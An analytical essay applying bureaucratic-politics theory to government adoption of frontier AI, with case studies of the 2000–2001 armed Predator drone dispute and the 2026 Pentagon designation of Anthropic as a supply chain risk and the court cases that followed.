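# Treating the state as many actors when governing frontier AI adoption

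## Why a government acts as several actors

Governments buy, test and regulate AI models and decide who else may have them. They usually give these jobs to different offices, which do not always agree. In the first half of 2026, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) excluded the AI developer Anthropic as a security risk, while the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff joined meetings with the company on how to respond to its new model, Mythos. The meetings appear in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices.

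Many proposals for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, treat "the government" as a single customer, regulator or signatory. They assume that a government has one set of aims, speaks with one voice and fully controls its own parts. This unitary-state assumption is often harmless as shorthand, but it causes problems when a plan needs several offices to act together, or when a company signs with one office and assumes it has settled matters with the rest.

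The opposing theory, bureaucratic politics, explains government action as the result of bargaining among officials and agencies with different interests and powers. Officials were familiar with such bargaining long before scholars named it. In March 1948, the first US secretary of defense, James Forrestal, met the Joint Chiefs of Staff at Key West, Florida, to settle which armed service would do what, and with which weapons. The agreement defined the services' main functions for the Cold War but did not end their quarrels over atomic weapons, as Andrew Imbrie notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019).

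### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison gave the theory its best-known form, first in the article *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In the article, Allison argued that most analysts of foreign policy use one model without noticing it, which he called Model I, the rational actor. In this model, a government has aims, lists its options, works out the consequences of each and picks the one that serves its aims best. Analysts who use the model see what a government did and ask what goal would make that a sensible choice.

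Allison's article discusses a question raised in a newspaper in 1967: why the Soviet Union was spending heavily on antiballistic missiles while it seemed to seek better relations with the United States. Allison argues that this is puzzling only if one assumes that a single, consistent decision-maker chose both policies. Without that assumption, there may be nothing to reconcile. The same applies when a government shuns an AI company through one department and consults it through another.

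Model II, organisational process, starts from the fact that governments act through large organisations, which act through routines. Leaders can trigger a routine and sometimes trim it, but they can rarely invent one at short notice. In 1914, for example, the Tsar could not really choose partial mobilisation, because the Russian army could mobilise only fully or not at all. On this model, the best forecast of what an agency will do next year is what it does now, with small changes.

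Model III is the bureaucratic politics model, which Allison called governmental politics in the book. Its main actors are individual officials in particular jobs: department heads, their staffs, and the career and appointed officials below them. A looser group of legislators, journalists and interest groups also takes part. Each actor has only part of the power over the outcome. They bargain through regular channels and against deadlines, on many issues at once. Sometimes one side wins outright, but more often the result is one that nobody intended.

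Allison compares the three models to three ways of interpreting a chess game on a screen that shows the moves but not the players. Most viewers would assume that one player is following a plan. After several games, a careful viewer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its pieces by routine, or several players who share the pieces and bargain over every move. A rook move that loses black a knight makes more sense if one of several players is responsible for protecting the rook than if all of black's moves follow a single plan.

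The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 4 October an interdepartmental committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that photographed Soviet missiles there did not take place until 14 October. An analyst using Model I would look for a reason to wait, and could point to the risk that Soviet air defences might shoot the plane down. Allison found that agencies had also argued over who should run the flight. The Air Force said such a dangerous flight should be under military control, the CIA replied that its own U-2s were better equipped and that intelligence flights were its job, and the State Department wanted something less risky, such as drones. In the end Air Force pilots trained to fly CIA aircraft. This was a typical Model III outcome that neither organisation had asked for, and it delayed the flight in a week when speed mattered a great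 deal.

Morton Halperin, a scholar who had worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that officials come to see the national interest through their own work. Members of an organisation sincerely believe that the country is safer when what they see as its central mission has money, staff and independence. This is the idea behind the old Washington saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". On this account, an intelligence officer and a procurement lawyer can read the same facts about an AI supplier in good faith and disagree about whether it is a tool or a liability.

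Halperin and Allison wrote in 1972 that senior officials are the main actors inside the executive branch. E-International Relations' *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* points out that this keeps the rational actor but moves it to a lower level, with bureaucrats now pursuing their interests as states were assumed to before. The same caution applies to agencies. Writing "the Pentagon wanted" can hide as much as writing "the United States wanted", because the Pentagon contains organisations with sharply different missions.

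### The arithmetic of many agreements

Divided government has a cost that arises even when nobody is hostile. Pressman and Wildavsky (1973), in *Implementation*, studied a federal programme to create jobs for the long-term unemployed in Oakland, California. The programme had money and goodwill, and it disappointed. Part of their explanation is a piece of multiplication. They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed along the way. Suppose each had a 99 percent chance of coming through, and that each was independent of the others. Then the chance of getting all of them is

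0.99 × 0.99 × … (70 times) = 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49.

So even if each step is nearly certain to succeed, the odds that the whole succeeds are slightly worse than even. At 95 percent per step, the chance that all 70 succeed is below 3 percent. Each step is a veto point, a place where one office can stop or delay a decision.

If six agencies must follow a rule, such as a ban on entering certain sensitive records into a commercial model, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require each agency to be about 98 percent reliable. Five compliant agencies would still deliver most of the benefit of a rule meant to save money, but when a rule is meant to keep information secret, a lapse by the sixth may undo the work of the other five.

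Elinor Bowen gave a good reply to this calculation in 1982. She argued that agreements are seldom independent and that officials can usually ask again after a refusal. If each of the six agencies agrees with probability 0.9 and gets an independent second chance at the same odds, each ends up complying with probability 0.99, and all six do so about 94 percent of the time. An official can also bundle several clearances into one negotiation, or sign up a respected agency first so that others follow. If the first agency agrees with probability 0.9, and the earlier agreements raise each later agency's probability to 0.98, the joint probability is about 81 percent.

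Correlation between agencies' decisions can also lower the chance that all of them comply. If six agencies each have a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all six do can be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, depending on how their decisions are correlated. It is 90 percent if the agencies always comply or refuse together, perhaps because all of them watch the White House. It falls to 40 percent if no two agencies ever refuse at the same time, as might happen if satisfying one agency's demands regularly upset another. Agencies that compete over budget and territory could well be nearer the lower end.

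These figures are not measurements. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined the model and found no empirical basis for its input probabilities; its "proof" of failure depends on the assumptions and the method of calculation. I think the exchange still shows that a proposal that needs the government to act has to name each office that must agree and say what happens if one of them does not.

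Having several actors work on the same problem can also raise the chance that at least one solves it. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, recall that the US Navy office in charge of the Polaris missile had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of n independent teams succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams that each have a 50 percent chance, that is 87.5 percent. Having many agencies hurts a government when it needs all of them to comply, but may help when it needs only one to spot a dangerous flaw in a model.

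### Objections to the theory

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, made the most quoted attack, which targets the idea that the permanent government traps the president. Presidents choose department heads partly for shared values, decide who gets a hearing, and can move a task to another agency or dismiss whoever resists. An agency's success therefore depends heavily on presidential favour, and Krasner argues that it is wrong to treat the president as one bargainer among many. When agencies do run their own policies, he says, it is usually because the president was not paying attention.

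Krasner draws several examples from the missile crisis. The secretary of defense first favoured diplomacy, although according to the Washington saying he should have wanted force. Some of the most influential advisers held no departmental post. Krasner attributes only five days of the ten-day U-2 delay to bureaucratic quarrelling, and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. The earlier decision to restrict flights over western Cuba reflected a worry, which the president shared, that losing a plane would cause diplomatic damage.

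A moral complaint underlies the historical argument. If the bureaucracy made a decision, voters have no elected official to punish for it. Krasner suspected that leaders would find this convenient. The concern is serious, and it applies to AI too, since a president could blame agencies for failing to agree without ever having asked them to.

Yet Krasner concedes the point that matters most for technology adoption, which is that Allison is more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they reach them. Kennedy gave the naval blockade of Cuba nearly full-time attention and still had exceptional difficulty controlling it. The Navy was using the blockade to practise forcing Soviet submarines to the surface when the president did not know that the Navy had made contact with Soviet vessels. If a president can have this much trouble controlling an operation he is watching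 closely, the same can happen with a rule on model procurement, which no president will watch for long.

Bendor and Hammond make a different criticism. They admire Allison's project but think his models are too loose to test. They sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether several share the same goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Models II and III should fall into different categories, but on their reading of the text both can have many actors, conflicting goals, limited rationality and incomplete information. Model III also includes so many factors, down to each official's personality and debts, that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the 1999 edition of the book, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow,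 left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

An analysis of government should distinguish conflicting goals from conflicting beliefs. Officials who want the same thing may still disagree about how to get it, but persuasion can settle that disagreement, whereas a conflict over goals usually takes a bargain or an order to resolve. Agencies with identical goals can also fail to coordinate because each sees a different part of the problem, so a government can fail to act as a single actor even without rivalry.

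The other repair concerns hierarchy, and explains why a president would bargain with people the president can dismiss. Bendor and Hammond give two reasons. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can make a decision politically damaging. Or they may know more than the president about whether a problem exists, what the good options are, or whether anybody carried out the last order. The second advantage is weaker than it looks, because a president who notices the gap can ask someone else. But when few senior officials understand a technology, the president may have trouble noticing the gap.

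The most awkward evidence for Model III comes from decisions on the make-up of US naval forces. In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, Rhodes (1994) found that shared ideas about what a navy is for explained these decisions better than the interests and relative power of the officers in charge, which did not account for them. Model III should explain these decisions if it explains anything, because the Navy has rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers, each with a stake in what the service buys.

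Rhodes's study seriously weakens the claim that an official's post predicts the official's position, but it does less to weaken the idea that governments contain several actors. Rhodes studied a single service, with one chief and a common professional culture. The CIA and the Air Force shared neither, and the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency don't either. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that an agency's stated reasons are a cover for protecting its budget, because officials sometimes believe what they say.

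### When agencies matter most

If presidents sometimes dominate and agencies sometimes do, the useful thing to know is when. Imbrie proposed four conditions in 2019, with AI in mind:

1. Agencies matter less in a crisis, when authority gathers around the president, and more in calm periods.
2. They matter more while officials are drawing up options and carrying out decisions, and less when a leader sets the agenda or picks among the options.
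3. They matter more when career officials make the decisions than when political appointees do.
4. They matter less on questions of using force, and more on dividing scarce resources.

*Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010) offers some independent support for Imbrie's list. It tested several theories on a war that had the president's attention while the military services were fighting over their post-Cold War budgets. It found that presidents were strongest in setting the agenda, choosing among options, and handling crises and matters of high politics. Bureaucratic politics best explained how options were formulated and how mid-level career officials behaved. These findings closely match Imbrie's list, but one war is weak evidence for a general rule, and buying a commercial AI model is very different from fighting a war.

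Imbrie concluded in 2019 that agencies would have a large say over AI because no crisis was forcing the pace, governments had reached the stage of formulating and implementing policy, and few leaders understood the technology. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Horizon describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and Vice President JD Vance joining Bessent to question technology executives about model security. By the first and third conditions, such urgency and the involvement of so many political appointees should have reduced the agencies' influence. Yet Treasury, which had little part in AI policy six months earlier, gained major new responsibilities. Appointees head departments, and an energetic one can enlarge a department faster than any career official could, so the third condition probably separates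 appointees from career officials too sharply.

### The American bodies

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 and a presidential memorandum on AI in national security assigned much of the work on AI security. The order created the category "covered frontier model" for models that the government designates because of their advanced cyber capabilities. The government invites the developers of these models to a voluntary review before release. The table draws mainly on Horizon's account of the most relevant US government bodies.

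| Body | Place in government | Role |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Pentagon | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity; its director decides which models count as covered frontier models |
| US Cyber Command | Pentagon | Military operations in cyberspace; its commander is also the NSA's director |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |
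| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Export controls, long on chips and since June 2026 on access to a model |
| Treasury Department | Cabinet department | Security of the financial sector; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Cyber defence of civilian federal systems |
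| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House | Coordinates cyber policy with a few dozen staff |
| Office of Management and Budget | White House | Budgets, and rules for how agencies use technology |
| General Services Administration | Independent agency | Negotiates purchases for civilian agencies |

Executive branch agencies settle common positions through the interagency process, the meetings and sign-offs that come before most joint decisions. Sometimes the president names a lead agency to take formal charge of a task that several share. Courts are outside this process and can suspend an agency's actions, and Congress controls agencies' funding.

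An agency can have a formal role without the capacity to carry it out. CISA received central tasks under the order after losing about a third of its staff in a year, and it was on its third acting director. One person can also hold more than one office. Marco Rubio was both secretary of state and national security advisor in mid-2026, which complicates the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit.

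### A rival explanation, and four questions

Much of what looks like a contest between agencies may have personal causes. A leader likes one company and dislikes another, or changes position after a conversation. Factions form around the leader and use whichever departments their members run. Horizon describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift. People have intervened in ways no one would expect from an organisation chart. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who by then co-chaired an outside council, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the executive order. The vice president took part in early discussions on AI security, though neither document gave that office a task.

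Krasner would be sympathetic to this explanation, and it deserves considerable weight in a highly personal administration. The two explanations predict different things. If agency missions drive events, a department's position should outlast its head, and offices with similar duties should take similar positions under different presidents. If persons and factions drive them, positions should swing when somebody leaves or falls from favour, even though the law and the mission stay the same. The two are often hard to tell apart with only a few months of events to go on. Neither explanation supports the assumption that the state is a single actor, because factions are several actors too, and even a dominant leader needs offices to carry out each change of mind.

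Bendor and Hammond advised using a few variables, such as authority, expertise and outside support, instead of Allison's many. Four questions are enough for most of this analysis, and the U-2 flight shows how they apply.

1. **Who held authority?** An interdepartmental committee could order the flight, but its order left open whether the CIA or the Air Force would fly it.
2. **What did each body want?** The CIA wanted to keep control of intelligence flights, the Air Force wanted military control of a dangerous mission, and the State Department wanted less risk of a diplomatic incident.
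3. **Which rule or bargain decided the outcome?** A bargain did: Air Force pilots in CIA aircraft.
4. **What would a unitary state have done?** It might still have hesitated over the danger, and it would have had the same engine trouble and the same weather. It would not have spent days deciding whose pilot should go. On Krasner's count, that difference comes to at most five days.

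## The armed Predator drone: the Air Force and the CIA, 2000 to 2001

The CIA and the Pentagon, which had both wanted to run the U-2 flight in 1962, argued in 2001 over another reconnaissance aircraft, the Predator drone. This time each wanted the other to pay, and the CIA's director doubted that the agency should fire the drone's weapon at all. The main account is chapter 6 of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, *From Threat to Threat*, which draws on interviews with most of the officials involved and on their memos.

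The Predator was small, slow and rather flimsy, with a 49-foot wingspan, a four-cylinder engine and a cruising speed of 80 knots (Whittle, 2011, *Predator's Big Safari*). A crew on the ground flew it by satellite link and watched its video. The CIA took an interest early, and *An Insider's Perspective on Innovation During Fiscal Austerity* (Strickland, 2013) gives the view of an officer who handled the project for the agency's director. A Navy-led office ran the first trials, and the Air Force gained full control only in 1998.

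In September 2000 the drone carried only cameras, so it could find a target but relied on cruise missiles from submarines in the Arabian Sea to hit it. On 28 September a Predator over Afghanistan filmed a tall man in white who was probably Osama bin Laden, but no submarine was in position to fire. Arming the drone would remove the need to wait for a submarine. It would also mean that the people watching the video could kill the man on it, so the choice of who flew the aircraft became much more serious.

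### Arming a surveillance aircraft

During the Kosovo war of 1999, an Air Force rapid-acquisition office called Big Safari fitted Predators with lasers that could mark targets for other aircraft. After the war, Air Combat Command removed and stored the lasers because they were not an official requirement for the drone. General John Jumper, who had suggested them, took over the command in early 2000 and was furious to find them gone. This is close to a pure case of Allison's Model II, in which organisations act by routine, because the Air Force lost the use of the lasers without anyone needing to oppose them.

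On 21 June 2000 Jumper told Big Safari to plan for arming the Predator with the Hellfire, a 100-pound Army anti-tank missile. Three weeks later he promised $3 million for the work. The project then faced two veto points. Congressional leaders had to approve it as a "new start". An Air Force legal office forbade hands-on work without that approval, so the team stopped for ten days. A Pentagon committee also had to decide whether a drone with a missile counted as a ground-launched cruise missile under a 1987 arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

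Until the committee ruled, nobody could attach a missile to a complete Predator, so the engineers took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from the launcher to the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all the work they could this way. The committee gave its approval on 22 December. On 21 February 2001, eight months after Jumper's order, a Predator fired its first live missile in flight.

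### Who would pay, who would fly it and who would fire

The argument about money began before the Predator was armed. In spring 2000 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, backed a plan to search for bin Laden with unarmed Predators. The CIA's operations directorate objected to the cost of about $3 million, which it said it did not have. The White House eventually made the CIA and the Pentagon split the cost. The CIA contributed $2 million and the Pentagon $2.4 million, according to the notes to the 9/11 Commission's report. Flights began on 7 September 2000, and officials rated 10 of the 15 missions successful.

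In 2001 the Air Force and the CIA disagreed over who would pay for a lost Predator, which cost about $3 million. The CIA might be able to borrow one, but Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, said the CIA should pay if it crashed, and the CIA disagreed. Expected losses could exceed what the CIA had paid for the whole trial, even though the price of one aircraft looks small for organisations of that size. If each flight carried a 5 percent chance of losing the aircraft, fifteen flights would lose 0.75 aircraft on average, at a cost of $2.25 million.

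Clarke wanted the unarmed flights to resume in the spring. Cofer Black, who headed the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, preferred to wait for the armed version. The Taliban had already sent fighter jets after one Predator, and Black feared that they would parade "a charred Predator in front of CNN", which would end the programme. Officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff shared his concern. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, discussed resuming the flights on 30 April. Its written summary recorded a consensus to resume them in July, and Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, remembered a decision. Black and the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, did not recall one, and the flights did not resume.

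George Tenet, the CIA's director, had more basic concerns about who was in the chain of command, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing this outside military command. When two senior CIA officials said they would happily pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority.

On 11 July Hadley ordered the agencies to settle the cost-sharing by 1 August and to have Predators that could carry missiles in place by 1 September, but the order failed. McLaughlin wrote on a later memo that it made little sense to invest before anyone had decided to fly an armed Predator. This was a fair point, and it meant that the agencies now had to settle command before they could settle funding.

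According to the Commission, the deputies concluded on 1 August that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with the drone, as an act of self-defence that would not breach the ban on assassination. Whittle writes that policymakers were still divided on the point on 4 September. The Commission's account is probably more reliable, because it rests on White House and CIA memos from the days around the meeting, while Whittle relies on an interim statement by the Commission's staff. Even in the Commission's account, the deputies left their superiors to decide who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire.

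Those superiors, the Principals Committee, met on 4 September. The table shows where the main offices stood by the end of that meeting.

| Office | Position |
|---|---|
| White House counterterrorism coordinator (Clarke) | Resume unarmed flights at once; use the armed version when ready |
| CIA director (Tenet) | Doubted that the CIA should operate a weapon; came round to unarmed flights |
| CIA Counterterrorist Center (Black) | Wanted a prompt decision on the armed version |
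| Deputy secretary of defense (Wolfowitz) | CIA should pay for losses; go after bin Laden as part of a larger air strike |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Myers) | Valued the drone for surveillance that could guide wider strikes |
| Secretary of state (Powell) | Department in favour; doubted that bin Laden would be an easy target |
| Treasury secretary (O'Neill) | Uneasy about trying to kill an individual |

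Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, concluded that the government needed the armed Predator but that the aircraft was not ready. The principals discussed whether the CIA or the Pentagon should have authority to fire but left the question unresolved, as the Associated Press reported in *Bush Stopped Pre-9/11 Predator Flights* (2004).

### Who held authority

The president, or the principals acting together, could have settled all of this. But the principals held 32 meetings on other subjects that year before their first on al Qaeda. This fits Krasner's argument that agencies run their own policies mostly when the president is not paying attention.

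A comparison of the two years supports the same conclusion. In 2000, when Clarke sat with the principals on counterterrorism matters, the White House imposed a cost split on the same two agencies, under the same CIA director. In 2001 Rice had Clarke's group report through the deputies, as other interagency groups did, and Hadley's attempt to dictate terms failed. The 2001 question was also harder because it involved killing someone, so the change in Clarke's standing can explain only part of the difference.

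### Whether missions and budgets explain the positions

Budgets explain the fight over who would pay fairly well. By early 2000 the CIA's bin Laden unit had spent 140 percent of its yearly allocation. But that spring the agency had moved more than $90 million between programmes, and Tenet wanted to spend most of it on purposes other than counterterrorism. The CIA could have found $3 million for an aircraft, but its managers ranked other work higher.

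Missions are a weaker guide to how the agencies behaved. Tenet hesitated to take the power to use the armed drone, and the Pentagon's representatives on 1 August took no position on who should have it, although agencies are commonly expected to seek new powers. Halperin's version of the theory can explain this, because an organisation may refuse a task that would distract it from its central mission. But if the theory can explain both taking a power and refusing it, this case is a weak test of it. Bendor and Hammond made much the same criticism of Allison.

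A person's job within the agency predicted their position on the armed Predator better than the agency itself did, so it would be misleading to describe the CIA as wanting one thing. Black, who worked on counterterrorism, wanted the weapon. Tenet and McLaughlin, who had to weigh it against everything else the CIA did, held back.

Jumper is the worst fit for a theory built on organisational interests. The Hoover Institution points out that the Air Force, "the service of pilots", led the adoption of unmanned aircraft. Whittle attributes the armed Predator mainly to Jumper's personal vision. Whittle's publisher belongs to the Air Force Association and had reason to favour an Air Force success story, but documents released by the National Security Archive (2014) confirm the key facts of the Air Force's part in arming the drone. Jumper's convictions and power to find $3 million both mattered,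 and the theory predicts only the second.

### What the attacks changed

Much of what followed 11 September supports Imbrie's first condition, that agencies matter less in a crisis. Within hours, Big Safari's director phoned the team and told them to pack. Three days later they were in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators, and soon a crew was flying the aircraft over Afghanistan from a control station in the CIA's car park. The Hoover Institution credits the secretary of the Air Force, James Roche, with removing the remaining bureaucratic obstacles.

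Money also stopped being an obstacle. Before the attacks, the Air Force had asked for $19.6 million to buy six replacement Predators. Afterwards, Congress approved $167.6 million to add missiles and new sensors to the existing fleet and buy four more aircraft.

Command was still unsettled on 7 October, when an Air Force-led crew, flying for the CIA, fired the first Hellfire from a Predator in combat. Whittle reports that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, ordered the shot. A *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *Never Mind, We'll Do It Ourselves* (Bierbauer, Cooter and Marks, 2021) recounts that Charles Wald, the general coordinating the air campaign, had not known that the CIA was operating armed drones in the same airspace, and demanded with an expletive to know who had fired. The arrangement resembled the compromise of 1962, when Air Force pilots flew CIA aircraft, and once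 again it left part of the military uninformed.

The Air Force and the CIA got along better at lower levels. Mark Cooter, the Air Force officer who commanded the missions in 2000, wrote that book with a CIA counterpart, and he said in a 2021 talk at the Mitchell Institute that they alternated chapters to show both sides. But the dispute over who should carry out strikes continued after the emergency. World Politics Review's *The Risks of Giving the CIA Expanded Drone Strike Authority* describes the agency seeking wider powers years later, during the war against Islamic State.

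Imbrie's condition therefore holds for decisions about whether and when to deploy, but much less for decisions about who should be in charge. It also needs to specify what counts as a crisis. Reports of terrorist threats had surged in the spring of 2001, but the bargaining continued through the summer and subsided only when the president regarded the country as at war. Writing about military AI in August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment expected even total war with a peer adversary to reduce most barriers to adoption, but not all.

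### What a unitary state would have done

Even a government with one set of aims would have lacked a usable weapon on 4 September. The Hellfire was an armour-piercing missile. In tests against a mud-brick building, it went through the wall and burrowed into the ground, and a person inside had a good chance of surviving. In the form planned until mid-2001, it also could not hit a moving vehicle. The 9/11 Commission found that the agencies' debates had little effect on when the drone was ready, and Jumper said he would be "shocked" to learn of any programme since the 1980s that had moved faster.

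The two clearances caused more delay than the quarrel did, but a unitary state would also have had to obey laws and treaties. It might, however, have ruled on the treaty sooner. The nine and a half weeks of waiting held up the first firing tests, although the team also lacked a new sensor for part of that time.

A unitary state would probably have differed by settling who paid and who gave the order while the engineers worked. It would also have known whether it had decided to resume unarmed flights. It might well have decided against them, since Black's reasons were serious and Cooter, weighing costs and benefits, had called further missions "senseless" in late 2000. A successful strike might not have prevented the attacks either. Tenet had told George W. Bush before the inauguration that killing bin Laden would have an effect but would not end the threat.

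### From one aircraft to software that many agencies share

Much of the Predator dispute came from scarcity. An aircraft over Kandahar could not also be over Iraq, only one crew could fly it at a time, and someone had to bear the $3 million loss if it crashed. By contrast, the Treasury and the Air Force can use the same frontier model at the same time. They may still compete for computing capacity, secure installations and people who understand the system, but they don't need to agree on who owns the model before either can start using it.

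That removes a cause of delay and also a reason to settle the rules. In 2001 the lack of agreement helped keep the drone on the ground. With shared software, each agency can start under its own rules, and conflicts between those rules may appear only after several agencies depend on the product. Fast adoption adds to this risk. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. Such a board probably could not have waived the new-start rule, which was a legal requirement.

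Tenet's questions apply almost unchanged to AI models. If a model helps to choose a target or break into a network, someone must still have lawful authority to order the act and be accountable for it, however many copies are running. Black feared that one Predator shot down on television could end the programme for everyone. Similarly, one agency's leak or quarrel with a developer could deprive other agencies of a model they all use.

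The Hellfire was a proven missile that the Army already had in the thousands, but it still needed months of changes and tests before it suited a different target. Likewise, an AI model that works well for one department's paperwork may need similar testing before another department relies on it in an operation, and the two departments will have to decide who pays for that testing.

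## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over one contract term. By early March at least a dozen agencies with no part in the dispute had stopped, or begun to stop, using Anthropic's models. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using a newer Anthropic model. By the end of September one federal court had struck down most of the government's measures and another had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion.

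The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails, memos and agency notices, gives the fullest account of the early months.

### The "any lawful use" term

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser usage rules than the commercial product. By January 2026 those rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

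In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" term, which would let it use the model for any legal purpose, including those Anthropic's usage rules prohibited. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, as part of the strategy that also set the 30-day target for adopting new frontier models.

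Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He objected to the surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. A promise to limit Claude to "lawful" uses would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

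Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft language with Amodei from December to March. He objected to terms that would constrain the military beyond what the law requires. He also said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. That condition would alarm a military planner, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

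In a second incident that added to the distrust, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

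### From a deadline to a designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

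Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company and barring anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with it.

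The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 5 March, by Lin's account, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 1 September.

Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under one of the laws Hegseth used. The officials who recommended this designation cited a risk analysis from the chief information officer and attached Michael's memo. Lin found that the memo contained the government's entire rationale, so the main evidence that Anthropic was a threat came from Michael, who had been negotiating with the company.

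Other agencies obeyed the president's post almost immediately. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received a message telling them "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of the company's products.

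The agencies moved together because they were all responding to the White House, which fits Krasner's view of presidential power. But the president's request was easy to carry out, since each agency could stop using Claude without anyone else's agreement. The armed Predator drone, by contrast, required the CIA and the Air Force to agree. A president's order is likely to work faster when it tells agencies to stop something than when it requires them to build something together.

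### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two similarly worded statutes. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Differences between the statutes decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
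| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Reach | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Procedure | The secretary notifies committees of Congress | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if the need is urgent |
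| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |

Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March. In San Francisco, it challenged the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. In Washington, it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the exclusion under section 4713. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under the 2018 Act, so Lin could not rule on that exclusion in the San Francisco case.

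This gave the government an advantage, because Anthropic had to win both cases to remove the legal bar on its products. If the cases had been independent and Anthropic had had an even chance in each, its chance of winning both would have been one in four.

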